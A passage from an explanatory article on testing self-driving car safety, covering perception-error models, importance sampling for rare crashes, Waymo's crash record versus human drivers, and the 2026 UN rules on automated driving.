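Sensor errors raise the same problem. Simulated camera images look different from real ones, so a detector trained on real images may fail in a simulator for reasons that don't apply on the road. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) therefore replaces both the camera and the detector with a perception-error model, which takes a short description of an obstacle and gives the probability that the real detector would detect it. The simulator doesn't need to produce any images, so each run takes roughly a tenth of the computation.

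To fit the model, they ran the YOLO-V3 detector on KITTI, a public collection of traffic images. They matched each labelled obstacle with the nearest detection, which gave 37,498 obstacles marked as detected or missed. They then trained a small neural network to predict this outcome from 14 numbers that describe the obstacle's type, position and rotation, and how much of it is hidden. The model covers missed obstacles but not false alarms.

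Innes and Ramamoorthy checked the model with five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four-fifths of the data and tests on the rest. The average penalty for wrong predictions was 0.226, compared with 0.260 for a baseline that always predicts the average detection rate. Given one detected and one missed obstacle, the model assigned the detected one a higher probability of detection 78 percent of the time.

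They then used the model to test automatic braking in the CARLA simulator. A car travelling at 70 kilometres per hour follows 15 metres behind another, which brakes abruptly. The following car makes an emergency stop when it detects an obstacle within 10 metres, so a crash happens only if the detector misses the car ahead many times in a row.

Such sequences are so rare that Innes and Ramamoorthy used importance sampling to find them. Their proposal distribution is a second network that sets the detection probability from the distance between the cars. They trained it in ten rounds of 100 runs, using the most dangerous runs from each round. To keep a few large importance weights from dominating the training, they raised each weight to the power of 0.1, which reduces a ratio of 10²⁰ between two weights to 100. The final estimate uses the full weights and 100 new runs, so it remains unbiased.

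The trained proposal leaves the detection probability almost unchanged at safe distances and lowers it as the cars get close. About half of the final runs ended in a crash. The estimated crash probability was 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ over ten repetitions. Plain Monte Carlo produced no crashes in 10,000 runs, so it could not provide a reference value for a probability this small.

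For comparison, a simpler proposal that misses the car half the time at every distance gave an estimate of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ from 100 runs, with a standard error of only 18 percent. That estimate looks more precise but is 33 orders of magnitude lower.

### Several misses in a row

A crash probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is roughly that of seven independent misses in a row, each with a probability of 1 percent (0.01⁷ = 10⁻¹⁴). If the true probability of a miss were 2 percent, seven in a row would be 128 times as likely.

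The data provide little evidence about which figure is right. At distances where safety is not yet a concern, the model predicts detection probabilities of 98 to 99.9 percent. At those rates, 1,000 similar cars in the dataset would include only 1 to 20 misses. Cross-validation hardly helps either. If every obstacle had a true miss probability of 2 percent and the model predicted 1 percent, the average penalty would rise by only about 0.004, compared with the 0.012 by which the chosen network beat the next-best model.

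As with the railway obstacle detector, the assumption that misses are independent matters even more. The model draws a new result at each timestep, based only on the 14 numbers. Suppose that low sun affects the camera in one approach in 1,000, and the detector then misses the car ahead in half of all images. The average miss probability rises only from 1 percent to about 1.05 percent. But the probability of seven misses in a row becomes

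0.001 × 0.5⁷ ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁶

which is about 800 million times the value for independent misses. The 14 numbers contain nothing about sunlight, weather or reflections. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that these factors affect detection and that their method relies on the model being well calibrated. To find out whether misses cluster, a tester would need video that shows the same car in successive images, and could then count how long the misses last.

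Models of traffic hazards can also rest on very little data. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) describes a drive as a random sequence of eight states, which depend on the car's speed, whether it is at a junction and whether it is braking for a hazard. The rates of change between states were estimated from recorded human driving. Cars driving fast between junctions began braking 2,870 times, but cars driving fast through a junction only twice began braking without slowing below the speed threshold.

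The estimated rate for the second change is 1,800 per hour, based on two observations. If waiting times are exponential, as Popov and colleagues assume, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 220 to 5,000 per hour. This change leads directly to one of the two states in which the model allows a serious accident. Popov and colleagues use the dataset mainly to illustrate the method and expect car companies to have far more data.

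### The crash record of a driverless fleet

Enough driving on real roads would avoid these modelling problems. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) examined how many miles this would take. As with simulated runs, showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below r per mile takes about 3/r miles without a failure. At one death per 100 million miles, roughly the US average, that is 300 million miles without a death. Innes and Ramamoorthy cite the paper to support their view that exhaustive road testing is infeasible.

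Driverless fleets have since driven far enough for researchers to measure the rate of more common crashes. In the July 2026 preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same urban areas between 2021 and 2024. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US car insurers.

Companies had to report even trivial contacts involving their highly automated vehicles to the US government, whereas human drivers usually report only more serious crashes to the police. To make the reports comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 incidents from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. At least two of the three authors had to agree on each case, and they kept the 22 percent judged yes or maybe. They compared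 only Waymo with human drivers because other companies don't publish enough mileage data. They excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
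| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| Total | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 percent lower than the human rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. The different mix of cities has little effect on this result. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city lowers the human average to 3.84, and Waymo's rate is still 67 percent lower.

Teoh and colleagues judged the incidents from short, often partly redacted descriptions, which is subjective, but misjudgements probably don't explain the result either. They classed 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents as too minor to report, and would have to be wrong about 139 of those 308 for the difference to disappear.

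A more serious limitation is that Waymo served only part of each urban area, while the human figures cover the whole area. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. This suggests that Waymo drove more on slow streets, but there are no mileage data by speed limit to correct for this. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower than the human rate, partly because almost half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty.

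The record also provides almost no evidence about how Waymo's rate of fatal crashes compares with that of human drivers. Waymo had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles. At the human rate of one fatal crash involvement per 45 million miles, 1.1 would be expected over that distance, and there would be about a one in three chance of having none.

### Comparing a forecast with the record

Teoh and colleagues did not test a forecast from simulation. None of the road studies discussed so far compares its simulated failure rate with the crash record of a fleet running the same software. A developer with both a simulator and a fleet could make this comparison, and some may have done so privately.

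Comparing a simulator's forecast crash rate with the recorded rate would require the same software, streets and definition of a crash in both. A record of 64 crashes would be consistent with any forecast between about 1.0 and 1.6 crashes per million miles. Even a correct forecast would mainly confirm the simulator's rate of common crashes, and its rate of fatal crashes could still be wrong by a factor of ten.

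The definition of a crash also matters for the roundabout. NeuralNDE counts any overlap between two vehicles as a crash, but Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of US crashes in 2019 were not reported to the police. If the recorded crash rate for the roundabout comes from police reports, a simulator calibrated to it will produce too few crashes.

### What the new UN rules require

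In June 2026, a UN vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, officials expect them to take effect in January 2027. The EU, which has had its own approval rules for such vehicles since 2022, backed the UN rules, which cover road vehicles but not trains.

Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". The summary in *ADS* (2026), from UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the rules, says manufacturers must combine virtual tests with track and road tests. A late amendment, which UNECE lists as a proposal from 10 June, would also require them to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation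 tools.

The draft rules set no single performance threshold, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. A UNECE session report similarly says that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. A manufacturer therefore doesn't have to show that its failure probability is below a fixed number.

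The published summaries do not mention rare-event sampling. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) scheduled more detailed guidance, then still a draft, for discussion in September. A manufacturer that used importance sampling in its safety case would presumably have to justify the nominal distribution as part of the credibility evidence. The rules also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after approval, which could supply the records needed to check simulated forecasts.

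### Checking the assumptions

Until such records exist, testers can check a simulator against data they did not use to build it. Holding out whole roads, seasons or types of weather is better than holding out randomly chosen images, because images from the same drive have the same light and traffic. The comparison should also focus on events close to failure, such as long runs of missed detections, because average accuracy is a poor measure of rare failures.

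Held-out data eventually run out too, so testers should also vary the assumptions about the tail. In the sensor example, suppose the crash probability must be below one in a million. The assumed standard deviation of 1 metre gives a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which meets the limit, but anything above about 1.05 metres does not. A tester would need roughly 770 readings to measure the standard deviation to within 5 percent, and would still have to rule out a wider tail. If the crash probability exceeds the limit under a plausible tail, the tester needs better sensor data rather than more simulation.

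Varying the assumptions does not always require new runs. If new data change the nominal distribution from n to n′, the tester can keep the old runs and recalculate their weights:

revised estimate = (1/N) Σ F(τ) n′(τ)/q(τ)

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 simulations, drawing the sensor errors from a bell curve centred on 5 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The estimated crash probability has a relative sampling error of about 2 percent, whether the real standard deviation is 1 metre or 1.1 metres.

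Reweighting becomes less reliable as the revised distribution moves away from the old one. In this example, the variance of the reweighted estimate becomes infinite if the revised standard deviation exceeds about 1.4 metres. The wide tail in the last row of the first table also makes the variance infinite, although only about 4 percent of its crashes involve errors larger than any the 10,000 runs are likely to contain.

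Long runs make reweighting harder. If the standard deviation changes from 1 to 1.1 metres at each of 100 timesteps, 10,000 plain runs have an effective sample size of about 1,000, and with 600 timesteps the reweighted runs are useless.

Reweighting the old runs also can't account for conditions that the simulator could not produce. If the simulator never included low sun, or drivers who behave differently around automated vehicles, the tester has to change the simulator and run it again.
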